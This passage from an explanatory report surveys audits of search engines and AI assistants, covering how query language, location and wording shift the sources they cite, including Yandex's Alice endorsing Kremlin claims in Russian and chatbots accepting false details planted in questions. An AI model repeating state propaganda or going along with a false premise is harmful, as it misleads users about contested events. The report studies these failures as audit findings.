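| Websites based in Russia | 75% | 36% |
| Websites connected with Russia's ruling elites | 40% | 31% |
| Pages with a conspiracy theory they did not debunk | 32% | 14% |

Google returned some independent news outlets based in Russia, but Yandex returned none. On both engines, roughly two thirds of the conspiracy theories came from websites connected with the Kremlin. Yandex may therefore have spread more of them because it favoured Russian websites, without any rule about the pandemic. Nearly all of the theories on Yandex that named a culprit blamed the United States. The percentages are high partly because one of the three queries was about a biological weapon, so the difference between the engines is more informative than either engine's figure.

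Changing the query language can have a similar effect on a single engine. In another study, described by Kravets and colleagues, researchers searched Google from five countries in November 2020. Conspiracy theories about the pandemic appeared at similar rates in results for Russian (6.9%) and English (6.6%) queries, but 35.5% of the theories in the Russian results blamed the United States, compared with 5.8% in the English results.

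### Search results before elections in five EU countries

Search results can also be heavily slanted in countries where the government doesn't censor political searches. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues tested Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Their software ran neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, in English and in each country's main language. The researchers then counted the parties and politicians named in the headlines and web addresses of 11,640 results.

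The radical right got the most mentions on all four engines. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all other political families combined. The pattern held across languages and countries, except on Google in Germany and Austria.

The researchers compared Google's results with three benchmarks because it isn't obvious how often a search engine should mention each party. The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its result in the previous election and 17 points above its share of news coverage. Its share of news coverage was therefore about 13 points above its share in the polls, which may explain part of Google's lean but not most of it. The researchers suggest several other possible causes, including user demand and some parties being better at getting their pages to rank highly, but could not test them.

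The study did not measure tone, so a mention can't be read as an endorsement. Most results led to general election websites that named no party. On Bing, only 7% of the European results mentioned a political person, party or group. The agreement among the engines is weaker evidence than it seems, since DuckDuckGo and Yahoo get results from Bing.

The study also tested two chatbots, in the local languages only. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, but not more than news coverage would. Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, did not share the search engines' strong lean. This suggests an assistant does not always pass on the slant of the search results it reads. But the two chatbots gave only 128 answers in total, and both refused some questions.

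Given the European results, an auditor who finds a similar lean in a country with political censorship has reason to check polls and news coverage before blaming the government.

### Baidu and Google AI summaries

Baidu and Google both cite sources in their AI summaries, so researchers can compare those sources. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (September 2026), Li, Guan and colleagues took 500 questions that people had typed into Bing, translated them into Chinese with Google Translate, and sent both versions to Baidu and Google from Milan between June 20 and July 10.

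Baidu produced a summary for 82% of the Chinese questions but only 4% of the English ones (20 of 500). The researchers left those 20 summaries out of the comparison of sources. They measured how concentrated the citations were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a search engine cites every website equally often and approaches 1 when a few websites get nearly all the citations.

| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
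|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a summary | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Different websites cited | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-cited website | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

The websites Baidu cited most included three of its own: the encyclopedia Baike, the publishing platform Baijiahao and the question-and-answer site Zhidao. The researchers counted these separately, so counting them as one source would further increase the share of citations going to Baidu's top source.

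The concentration figures are inconsistent with the stated counting method. Li and colleagues write that they counted each website at most once per summary, but 27.1% of Baidu's 6,154 references is about 1,668, and Baidu produced only 410 summaries. Google's figure for Chinese has the same problem. The counts probably include repeated citations of one website within a summary, which could inflate the Gini coefficients. Repeats don't affect the number of different websites, however, and Baidu cited less than a sixth as many as Google did in Chinese.

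The overlap between the two engines' Chinese summaries also depends only on lists of distinct websites. The lists contained 443 and 2,843 websites, with 103 in common, so together they contained 443 + 2,843 − 103 = 3,183 distinct websites. The domain overlap (Jaccard) is the number of shared websites divided by this total, or 103/3,183 = 0.032.

This number makes the engines look more different than they were, because two lists of such different lengths cannot overlap much. If Google had cited every website that Baidu did, the overlap would still have been only 443/2,843 = 0.16. Google's Chinese summaries cited 23% of Baidu's websites. Google's Chinese and English lists had an overlap of 0.034, so changing the language on Google changed the websites about as much as changing the search engine did.

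The AI summaries were more alike than the sources. For the 331 questions that received all three summaries, the researchers used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The median similarity was 0.81 between Baidu and Google in Chinese, 0.79 between Google's two languages, and 0.70 between Baidu in Chinese and Google in English. The measure used only the opening of longer summaries. It also does not measure factual agreement, so two summaries on the same subject can score highly even if they disagree on an important point.

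Similar answers are unsurprising because people had asked how long to steam artichokes, where the Amur leopard lives and what a teacher in Texas earns. Baidu has no obvious political reason to censor any of these, so the audit measures how concentrated the sources are, not how much Baidu censors. A Gini coefficient of 0.895 is not evidence of political filtering, because a company may favour its own encyclopedia to keep visitors. Baidu may also behave differently for users in mainland China than it did for researchers in Milan.

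The narrow range of sources could still matter for political questions. Zhidao is one of the platforms whose censorship rules Citizen Lab counted in 2023. If Baidu's summaries rely as heavily on Baidu's own platforms for politics as they do for leopards, they could easily leave out information that those platforms omit. Repeating the audit with political questions could test this.

### Health answers and local sources

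Google also cites its own company's websites, such as YouTube. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected 1,920 responses to health queries on Google and Baidu across 12 countries in May 2026. In the United States, Google's summaries cited YouTube more often than the Mayo Clinic or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Baidu most often cited Bohe, an independent medical website, followed by Baike and other Baidu platforms.

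For questions in English, local websites made up 48% of Google's sources in Australia and 41% in the United Kingdom, but 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. The researchers identified local websites by the national endings of their web addresses, so they may have missed Indian and Nigerian organisations with .com addresses. In four Asian countries, the researchers also asked the same questions in a main local language.

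| Country | Local sources, English question | Local sources, local-language question |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |

Using the local language raised the share of local sources 3.5 to 13.5 times, depending on the country, even when the search location stayed the same. More local sources often improve answers for patients, because hospitals and drug approvals differ between countries, but they may not improve answers to political questions if the government controls most of the local press.

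Google wrote summaries for about 90% of queries about common conditions but only 42% of those about traditional Chinese medicine. Baidu summarised traditional Chinese medicine queries more often than Google did, and its summaries were more favourable to the practice, though they also gave clearer safety warnings. A language model scored the tone, and the comparison can't separate the influence of Baidu's sources from that of Baidu's own model.

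### Yandex's Alice in three languages

Political questions can reveal restrictions that questions about health and leopards do not. In January 2026 Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, published a test comparing Yandex's assistant Alice with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes the test, which had seven questions about false or misleading Russian narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. The researchers asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers.

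In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims in six of seven answers and never refused. In English, it refused six of the seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

With only seven questions, a single answer changes a percentage by 14 points. If the questions were a random sample of possible questions about the war, the true rate of endorsement in Russian could be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%. The difference between languages is less easily explained by chance. If language had no effect, six refusals in one language and none in the other would occur only about once in 200 tests.

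DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven answers and gave one misleading answer. For example, DeepSeek called the invasion a "special military operation". Samokhodskyi suspects that state media dominate the Russian text such models learn from. That is plausible, but Russian search results could have the same effect, and two answers are too few to show how common the problem is. The four Western chatbots answered 86% to 95% of the questions accurately and never endorsed the propaganda, though some answers presented established facts as a matter of perspective.

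*Yandex*, an article from the EU's anti-disinformation project EUvsDisinfo republished by Res Publica, quotes a screen recording of Alice answering a question in English about Bucha. Alice first wrote, "No, there is no convincing evidence that Ukraine organized mass killings in Bucha." A refusal then replaced this answer: "There are topics where I might be wrong. It's better to keep quiet."

This points to an output filter, which checks the text after the model has written it. The model had enough accurate information to answer, whether from training or from a search, and missing pages would not explain why a sentence already on the screen was deleted. If Alice had inherited the filtering from its sources, it would more likely have given a vague answer or repeated the official version from the start, leaving nothing to replace.

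Samokhodskyi goes further in *I tested Russia's AI*, an opinion article for the Kyiv Independent, and concludes that Alice "is programmed to hide" the truth. But on the project's methods page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, he says the goal is to evaluate bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality". The recording is good evidence that a filter removed that answer, but it doesn't explain the Russian answers, which Alice did not withhold.

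Those answers may have come partly from Alice's sources. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that the head of Russia's presidential human rights council complained that Alice was still refusing to discuss Bucha or the status of eastern Ukraine. A year later, Meduza (2025) found that Yandex's AI had gained access to Ruwiki, a censored Russian alternative to Wikipedia, and no longer dodged questions about Putin, though its answers remained vague. Yandex may have decided that it could let the model answer once the model had access to approved pages.

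The timing fits, but Yandex could also have retrained the model or loosened its filter during the same period. Turning off Alice's access to Ruwiki and web search would help distinguish between these explanations.

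## Laboratory experiments on language and retrieval

In one audit, changing a question from English to Chinese changed most of the websites that Google's AI summaries cited. Researchers could not determine the cause from the audit, because the query, the ranking and the model that wrote the summary may all have contributed. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the content of the pages the same and change only the language. They can also test an assistant's retriever, which finds and ranks pages, separately from its reader, the language model that writes an answer from them.

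The simplest retrievers match words. A Korean question shares few words with an English page, so a keyword search in Korean rarely finds English pages. Most newer retrievers turn the question and each page into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank pages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. Developers train multilingual retrievers to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. But the embedding also reflects the text's language, so two texts in the same language end up closer together than their meanings alone would put them.

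### Translating pages to see how far they rise

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured this effect with a score they call MultiLingualRankShift. A retriever first ranks passages in several languages. The researchers then translate the foreign passages into the question's language, rank them again and count how many places each one rises:

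score = 100 × places gained ÷ places gained if every translated passage had risen to first

Suppose a Korean question returns five passages, and the third and fifth are in English. After translation into Korean, they rise to first and fourth. They gained 2 + 1 = 3 places out of a possible 2 + 4 = 6, so the score is 50. To measure how much English raises a passage's rank for a Korean question, the researchers translate passages into English instead. Passages that fall count as zero, so even a random shuffle of 50 passages would score 34 on average, and only the differences between scores are informative.

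Park and Lee used 2,827 factual questions in eight languages, with Wikipedia as the collection of pages. With the retriever BGE-M3, English scored higher than the question's own language for all seven non-English languages. The gap ranged from 0.15 points for Japanese to 7.45 for Portuguese. They attributed this to the abundance of English in such models' training text.

The result may depend on the translator. When Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the translator, the results for Korean questions showed a 4.6-point preference for Korean over English, compared with a 2.3-point preference for English in the main test. The second test covered only the top ten passages, so the translator may not be the only reason for the reversal.

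### Correcting for where the answers are

A year later, both researchers were part of a larger group that disputed that retrievers prefer English. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a retriever may return English pages because those pages contain the answers. They paired every question with each of 13 languages, which gave 36,751 pairs. For 73% of these, the page labelled as correct was in English Wikipedia. Each of the six other languages they list accounted for between 0.5% and 1.4%.

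These figures overstate the imbalance. The labels came from English Wikipedia, and a Korean page counts only if Wikipedia links it to the labelled English page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other Korean pages may contain the answer.

To separate preference from circumstance, they used a regression, which predicts the rank-shift score for each pair of question language and page language:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ log(exposure) + b₂ log(collection size) + b₃ log(passage length) + b₄ log(answer availability) + b₅ log(local topics) + b₆ (same language)

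Exposure is the page language's share of the top 50 results. Answer availability is the share of questions with a labelled page in that language. "Local topics" is the share of questions about places where people speak that language, so a question about Hong Kong's return to China counts towards Chinese. The last term is 1 if the two languages match and 0 if they don't. The regression fits the weights b₀ to b₆ to the observed scores, with a penalty on large weights. The corrected score, DeLP (debiased language preference), is the observed score minus the predicted one, plus the overall average.

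| Language of the question | Own language, before | English, before | Own language, corrected | English, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

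The scores are averages over three encoders, the models that produce the embeddings. Across these seven languages, the correction lowered the score for English by an average of 6.7 points and raised the score for the question's own language by 0.9. Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour pages in the language of the question. Their table only partly supports this. The question's own language scores highest for Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese and English questions, but Japanese scores very slightly higher than Korean for Korean questions, and English still scores highest for French, Italian and Spanish questions.

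The correction may also remove too much, because exposure depends partly on the retriever's own preferences. A retriever that favours English will put more English pages in its top 50, and the regression will adjust for them as if they were only a background condition. After correction, retrieval for Italian questions even appears to favour Chinese pages (40.6) over Italian ones (39.1). Park and colleagues attribute strong scores for Chinese to the large amount of Chinese in the encoders' training data, but before the correction Chinese scored only 34.3 for Italian questions.

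The same-language term is also a problem because, without the penalty on large weights, it would have absorbed all of the average preference for the question's own language. The size of the remaining preference therefore depends on how strong a penalty the researchers chose.

Park and colleagues also tested DeLP by moving the correct answers from Korean to English in steps, which should not change a true measure of preference. DeLP still varied by 9.6 points, compared with 10.4 for the uncorrected score.

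Their point about the benchmark holds even if the correction is imperfect. Developers often translate a question into English before searching because this raises test scores. With the model Qwen3-235B, translation raised accuracy on Chinese questions from 37.5 to 59.5, though it lowered it on German ones from 63.8 to 60.7. A benchmark with answers labelled on English Wikipedia favours translation, which would work less well for a scandal that only local reporters had covered.

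### Differences between retrievers

*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) needed no such correction because it tested retrievers on passages that exist in several languages. One of its collections, XQuAD, has 240 paragraphs, each in 12 languages. Every version of a paragraph contains the same answer, so availability cannot explain which one a retriever ranks highest. The researchers measured how often the top-ranked version was in the question's language. For a retriever that ignored language, this would happen about one time in 12, or 8%.

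| Retriever | Ranks the question's language first | Relevance score, all translations counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 99.9% | 69.9 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 98.8% | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5% | 92.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4% | 88.1 |
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 51.5% | 94.9 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 23.5% | 70.6 |

All 33 retrievers in the study favoured the question's language more than chance would predict, but the strength of the preference varied widely. For Korean questions and Korean pages, the rank-shift measure gave similar scores to two of the three encoders behind DeLP, 41.2 for BGE-M3 and 43.0 for MiniLM, so it may miss much of the difference between retrievers. This may be because BGE-M3 produced the initial ranking in both cases.

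The XQuAD results are also evidence against a general preference for English. If Qwen3-Embedding-8B strongly favoured English, it should often rank the English version first for Greek and Russian questions. It ranked the Greek version first for 97% of Greek questions and the Russian version first for 94% of Russian ones, but the Spanish version first for only 61% of Spanish ones.

Other recent experiments mostly agree that retrieval favors pages in the question's language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) isolates this preference by retrieving 20 pages, discarding the correct ones and counting the languages of the rest. The remaining pages are all irrelevant, so their content does not easily explain a surplus in the question's language. Removing language information from the embeddings reduced that surplus. *SHIFT* (2026) reports a similar improvement from subtracting an estimate of each language's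 contribution from the page embeddings. The language information in the embeddings is therefore probably one cause of the preference.

English pages may still have an extra advantage at a later stage, when many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the first results. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), rerankers favoured both English and the question's language, and pages in those two languages made up about 60% of one reranker's selections.

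Training may explain why retrievers differ so much. Qwen3-Embedding was trained on pairs in which the question and the relevant passage were in different languages, while multilingual-e5 was trained on pairs in one language. Jang and colleagues caution that the models also differ in other ways. But *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) supports the training explanation, finding that further training on matched texts greatly reduced the same-language bias of another model, XLM-R.

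In a larger collection of 122 language variants, Jang and colleagues found that retrievers that missed the question's language often chose a version in a related language. They grouped Ukrainian with Russian and the other Slavic and Baltic languages. A Ukrainian question might therefore bring up Russian pages when the retriever fails to find Ukrainian ones, although the researchers did not report results for that pair separately.

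### Which pages the reader cites

The model that reads the retrieved pages may still favour some languages over others. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linguistic Nepotism* with 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Human annotators had already used Bing to find relevant English pages, an average of about 3.5 per question. OpenAI's o3 model used those pages to write a short answer to each question, with a citation after each sentence. Three other models and an automatic check then verified the citations, leaving 792 correctly cited sentences.

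The researchers showed each sentence and its set of pages to six open-weight models and asked for the number of the page to cite. They then translated the correct page into one of eight other languages with Google Translate, left the rest in English and asked again, so any change in accuracy came from the translation.

| Language of the correct page | Llama-3.3 70B | Gemma-3 27B | Aya23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
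| English | 85.9% | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| French | 77.4% | 79.0% | 48.5% |
| Russian | 74.5% | 77.1% | 48.1% |
| Chinese | 74.1% | 75.4% | 46.3% |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 78.4% | 43.2% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 74.0% | 22.4% |

All six models cited the English version most accurately. For most of them, the gap between the English and translated versions was largest when the correct page was in the middle of the list. Part of the gap arose because the translated page was the only one not in English. When the researchers translated all the pages into Arabic, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy recovered to 77.4%, still well below its score in English.

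Preference may not explain the whole gap. The o3 model wrote each sentence from the English pages, so the sentence probably shares more wording with the English version, which makes the two easier to match. Translation errors could matter too. Ki and colleagues found almost no correlation between estimated translation quality and accuracy, but when they switched to another translation system whose Arabic translations scored worse, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy on Arabic pages fell from 67.3% to 21.1%.

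The preference changed with the question's language. In a second test, the researchers used questions and pages originally written in the eight other languages and translated only the correct page into English. In all eight languages, all six models cited the original page more accurately than its English translation. With Russian questions, for example, Gemma-3 27B chose the correct page 77.7% of the time when it was in Russian and 67.0% when it was in English. This time, any translation errors would have counted against the English page.

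Park and Lee found a related effect on the answers. When they translated all retrieved passages into one language, Llama-3.1 8B scored 49.9 on Korean questions with Korean passages and 26.5 with English ones. But the scoring favoured Korean passages, because it compared short strings of characters in the model's answer with those in the correct answer, and a Korean passage supplies the Korean spelling.

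### When an irrelevant page is in the preferred language

Ki and colleagues also gave the models one relevant page and one irrelevant page on a similar subject, using 231 English questions about Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.3 70B cited the relevant page 97.4% of the time when both pages were in English, and 92.6% of the time when the relevant page was in Spanish and the irrelevant one in English. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations of model and language, usually by less than five points. The largest drop was 17 points, for Aya23 8B with Swahili, a language its developers do not list as supported.

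The experiment by Ki and colleagues shows that language sometimes leads a model to choose a less relevant page. They conclude that "language itself exerts a stronger influence than document relevance", but their results do not support so strong a claim, since most of the models still chose the relevant page in the great majority of cases.

For questions in languages other than English, the models generally did worst when the relevant page was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question's language. This combination matters most for slant because, if a Persian speaker asks about a protest and the search returns a detailed report in English and a vague official statement in Persian, the model may give the Persian page more weight than it deserves.

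*Where's Waldo?* (2026) distinguishes pages that omit a fact from pages that contradict it. Models received Wikipedia articles on the same subject in English and another language, along with a question in one of those languages. Changing the question's language made little difference to the answer when only one article contained the fact, but much more when the articles disagreed. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test of 100 questions, which added four documents from OpenAI's web search tool to the two articles.

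An assistant may therefore handle omissions in local sources better than false statements. If a local page leaves out an arrest, the model can take the fact from an English page, provided the search returned one. The model is more likely to give different answers in the two languages if the local page denies the arrest.

### Why users may want pages in their own language

Jang and colleagues argue that search engines should often favour sources in the language of the question. People can check a source only if they can read it, and studies of multilingual search have found that users prefer results in the language they searched in. A Thai speaker who asks about a medicine gains little from a citation to a Greek page, even an accurate one.

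A model may also answer better from pages in the language of the question. Jang and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-7B the same correct passage either in English or in the language of the question. When the question was not in English, the English passage made answers less accurate and the model more likely to reply in the wrong language.

Among the 33 retrievers, those with a stronger preference for the question's language tended to have lower relevance scores, with a correlation of −0.40 on XQuAD. This is partly due to the scoring, which counts all 12 versions of a passage as correct and so penalises a retriever that returns only one. BM25, for example, has the lowest relevance score of any retriever on XQuAD, but it placed the version in the question's language among its top 20 results for 98.6% of questions.

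The drawback was clearer in the collection of 122 language variants, where BM25's first result was in the right language but about the wrong subject for 44% of questions. Users might not notice this failure, because the page is readable and looks local.

Jang and colleagues limit their argument to people who need to read or check the evidence in their own language. They accept that foreign pages may be better for bilingual users, or for anyone asking about a subject with better sources elsewhere. The argument is also strongest when the available pages say the same thing, as translations do. A Russian state news report and a BBC report on the Bucha massacre give different accounts, so choosing between them by language also determines which account the user gets.

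### What Wikipedia and translated pages leave out

Most of these experiments use Wikipedia, where volunteers in many countries edit each language edition and usually cite sources. Articles in different languages can disagree, especially about history and borders, which is why the benchmark BordIRlines uses territorial disputes. But a test built on Wikipedia does not reproduce a filtered web index, or a language in which a government owns most of the newspapers and blocks the rest.

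When Ki and colleagues translated an American web page into Russian, the translation kept the original's facts and point of view. This isolated the effect of language, as intended, but it meant that their models never had to choose between a page that served a government and one that did not.

The experiments also give the retriever or the reader a set of pages that contains the answer, or at least one side of a disagreement, but a filtered index may contain neither.

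These tests also omit the step in which an assistant rewrites the question, and commercial assistants rely on search engines whose ranking methods are secret. In the MLAIRE study, retrievers' preference for the question's language ranged from 23.5% to 99.9% on a single collection, so a laboratory result for one retriever is weak evidence about the search engine behind ChatGPT or Claude.

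## What deployed assistants cite: language, country and state control

Researchers study what commercial assistants cite by putting questions to a live product and recording the websites in its answers. These audits are realistic because they cover every step from the search query to the final citation, but researchers can rarely tell from them which step caused a result.

### Shopping questions in six languages

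Governments have little reason to censor product reviews, so questions about consumer products give a rough idea of how much sources change with language alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, translated 100 English questions about the best laptops, electric cars and other products into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. They sent all six versions to Google's ordinary search and to four AI systems with web search. For each question, they calculated the domain overlap between the results for the English version and those for each translation, which is 0 if the two share no websites and 1 if their websites are the same.

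| System | Overlap between English and the other languages | Language of the websites cited for non-English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | Mostly below 0.1 | Over three quarters Japanese for Japanese questions, but over three quarters English for Chinese ones |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Near 0 | More local than Google |
| Perplexity | Similar to Google, with a few higher values | More local than Google |
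| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Slightly higher than Google, up to 0.32 | Roughly balanced |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Much higher than Google | Far more English than Google |

Some of this change would occur in any language, because assistants do not cite the same websites every time. Chen and colleagues also tested reworded English questions on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, but not Claude, and the overlap was often between 0.3 and 0.7. Translation therefore changed the sources much more than rewording did.

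If assistants treated political questions the way they treat questions about phones, ChatGPT would take on most of the local press's slant, and Claude would avoid much of it but also miss local reporting. The results for political questions may differ, however, because every popular phone has English reviews, while many local news stories have no English coverage.

### Same-day news in six languages

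In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write these articles in their own languages rather than translating them from English. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day, on details such as a date, a figure or a speaker's name. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers in total.

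The chatbots answered between 88.9% and 91.3% of the questions correctly for five of the services, but only 79.3% for Hindi, the worst language for all six chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that without GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, the error rate was still about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% for the other services. The multiple-choice format raised all of these scores. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

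The chatbots read Hindi well but had trouble finding the right Hindi pages. Turning search on raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points for American news but by only 15 points for Hindi news. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search found too little relevant material, and in 32.7%, the chatbot relied on a page about the same subject that gave different details. Together, these retrieval failures accounted for over 70% of the errors, though the figure is approximate because all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the cases.

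One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry website that gave 10% to 12%. The test marked this answer wrong because it differed from the BBC's. Part of the Hindi gap therefore reflects disagreement between sources. Another part comes from the choice of stories, since BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots answered less accurately in every language. But even on education stories alone, the chatbots did worse in Hindi than in the other languages.

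English Wikipedia was the most-cited website for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations, or about 143 based on the daily totals. Aaj Tak, the most-cited site that publishes mainly in Hindi, had 2.2%, or about 101. English pages did not necessarily outnumber Hindi ones, because Hindi news is spread over many websites.

Replacing local pages with English ones has a different effect where a government controls the local press. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language site, received 2.2%. Someone who asks in Russian may get more foreign reporting than a Russian search engine would offer. For Arabic questions, however, GPT-4o mini cited Al Jazeera most, and most of its other citations went to two Egyptian newspapers and the Arabic site of RT, Russia's state broadcaster. A question based on a BBC article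 could thus lead an Arabic speaker to a Russian state outlet.

In the shopping test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly cited English sites, but for news, Claude 4.5 Sonnet often cited Aaj Tak in Hindi and Zerkalo, an independent Belarusian site, in Russian. Both the model and the subject had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference, and a finding about one version of an assistant may not apply to the next.

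### The same question from different countries

Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States. A search engine that takes location into account may return more English pages to an American server than to a phone in Delhi, so the test may overstate the use of English sources for Hindi questions.

An experiment with English questions suggests that location alone can affect which sources chatbots cite. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions about false or misleading claims from pro-Kremlin websites. They asked them from Manchester and from Bern on April 22, 2025. After adjustment for differences between the chatbots, the odds that an answer cited an outlet controlled by the Russian regime were 58% lower in Manchester than in Bern.

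A difference this large would be unusual by chance if all 416 answers were independent (p < 0.05). But the answers came from asking 13 questions repeatedly, so the evidence is weaker than 416 independent answers would provide. The study also does not explain why Switzerland and Britain differed. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with audits that change language and country together, because they can't separate the two effects.

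### How often state-controlled outlets appear

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran the largest of these audits to count Russian state sources in several languages. Its researchers wrote 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, translated them from English into Spanish, French, German and Italian, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). For each translated language, they connected through a country where it is spoken.

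Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. ISD counted official websites, state-controlled media such as RT and Sputnik, and covert sites with ties to the state. It did not count pro-Russian influencers, whom Grok sometimes cited.

The wording of the question affected how often assistants cited Russian state sources. ISD asked about five topics, each in three ways. On conscription, for example, the neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. The biased version asked when Ukraine would surrender given its recruitment problems, and the "malicious" version asked for examples of Ukraine forcing men off the street into the army. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

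With 100 answers per group, a gap as large as the one between 11% and 24% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the answers were independent. They weren't fully independent, because each group contained only five questions and their translations. A malicious question also asks for evidence for one side, so an assistant that cites a Russian outlet may be following instructions.

Suzgun and colleagues found that a question's wording also affects accuracy. When they added one false detail to each question about American news, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Assistants can therefore reinforce a mistaken belief even in a language with plenty of independent news.

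The language of ISD's questions mattered less than their wording. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. With so few answers, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The higher and lower rates differ by 5 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point gap in the same direction to a 9-point gap in the other.

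### FDD's 57% and its definition

FDD reports a much higher figure, finding what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions in English about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and told them to cite their sources.

FDD's definition is broad. Its list includes RT's sister service Sputnik and China's Xinhua, but also Al Jazeera, the South China Morning Post, Singapore's Channel News Asia and the text of China's constitution. Researchers disagree about which of these outlets a government controls. Al Jazeera's status matters most, because FDD found it in 52% of cases. Some official sources are also hard to avoid. An assistant that explains Beijing's position on Taiwan has good reason to cite China's foreign ministry.

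FDD's figures also suggest that the 57% is a share of questions rather than of individual answers. FDD counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera. If each of the three chatbots answered about 180 questions, there were about 540 answers, and 52% of those would be about 281, more than the number of citations. The 52% for Al Jazeera is therefore probably the share of questions for which at least one chatbot cited it. If FDD calculated the 57% in the same way, the share of individual answers citing a state-aligned outlet could be as low as 19%.

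For neutral questions about Ukraine, Russian outlets such as the state news agency TASS and the Pravda network appeared 20% of the time. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. Claude cited it when FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, while Google's first 100 results for the same question included no Pravda pages. This difference may come from the search engines, since Claude searches with Brave, though FDD presents it as a failing of the chatbot.

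FDD tested the assistants on the chat websites that ordinary people use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited far fewer state-aligned outlets when FDD repeated part of the test through the API, the connection that developers use. For neutral questions about Gaza, citations of Turkey's Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2, and the share of questions with an Al Jazeera citation fell from 70% to 45%. FDD could not explain the difference. Researchers often use APIs because they are faster, so their audits may underestimate how often ordinary users see state media.

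### Comparing chatbots with ordinary search

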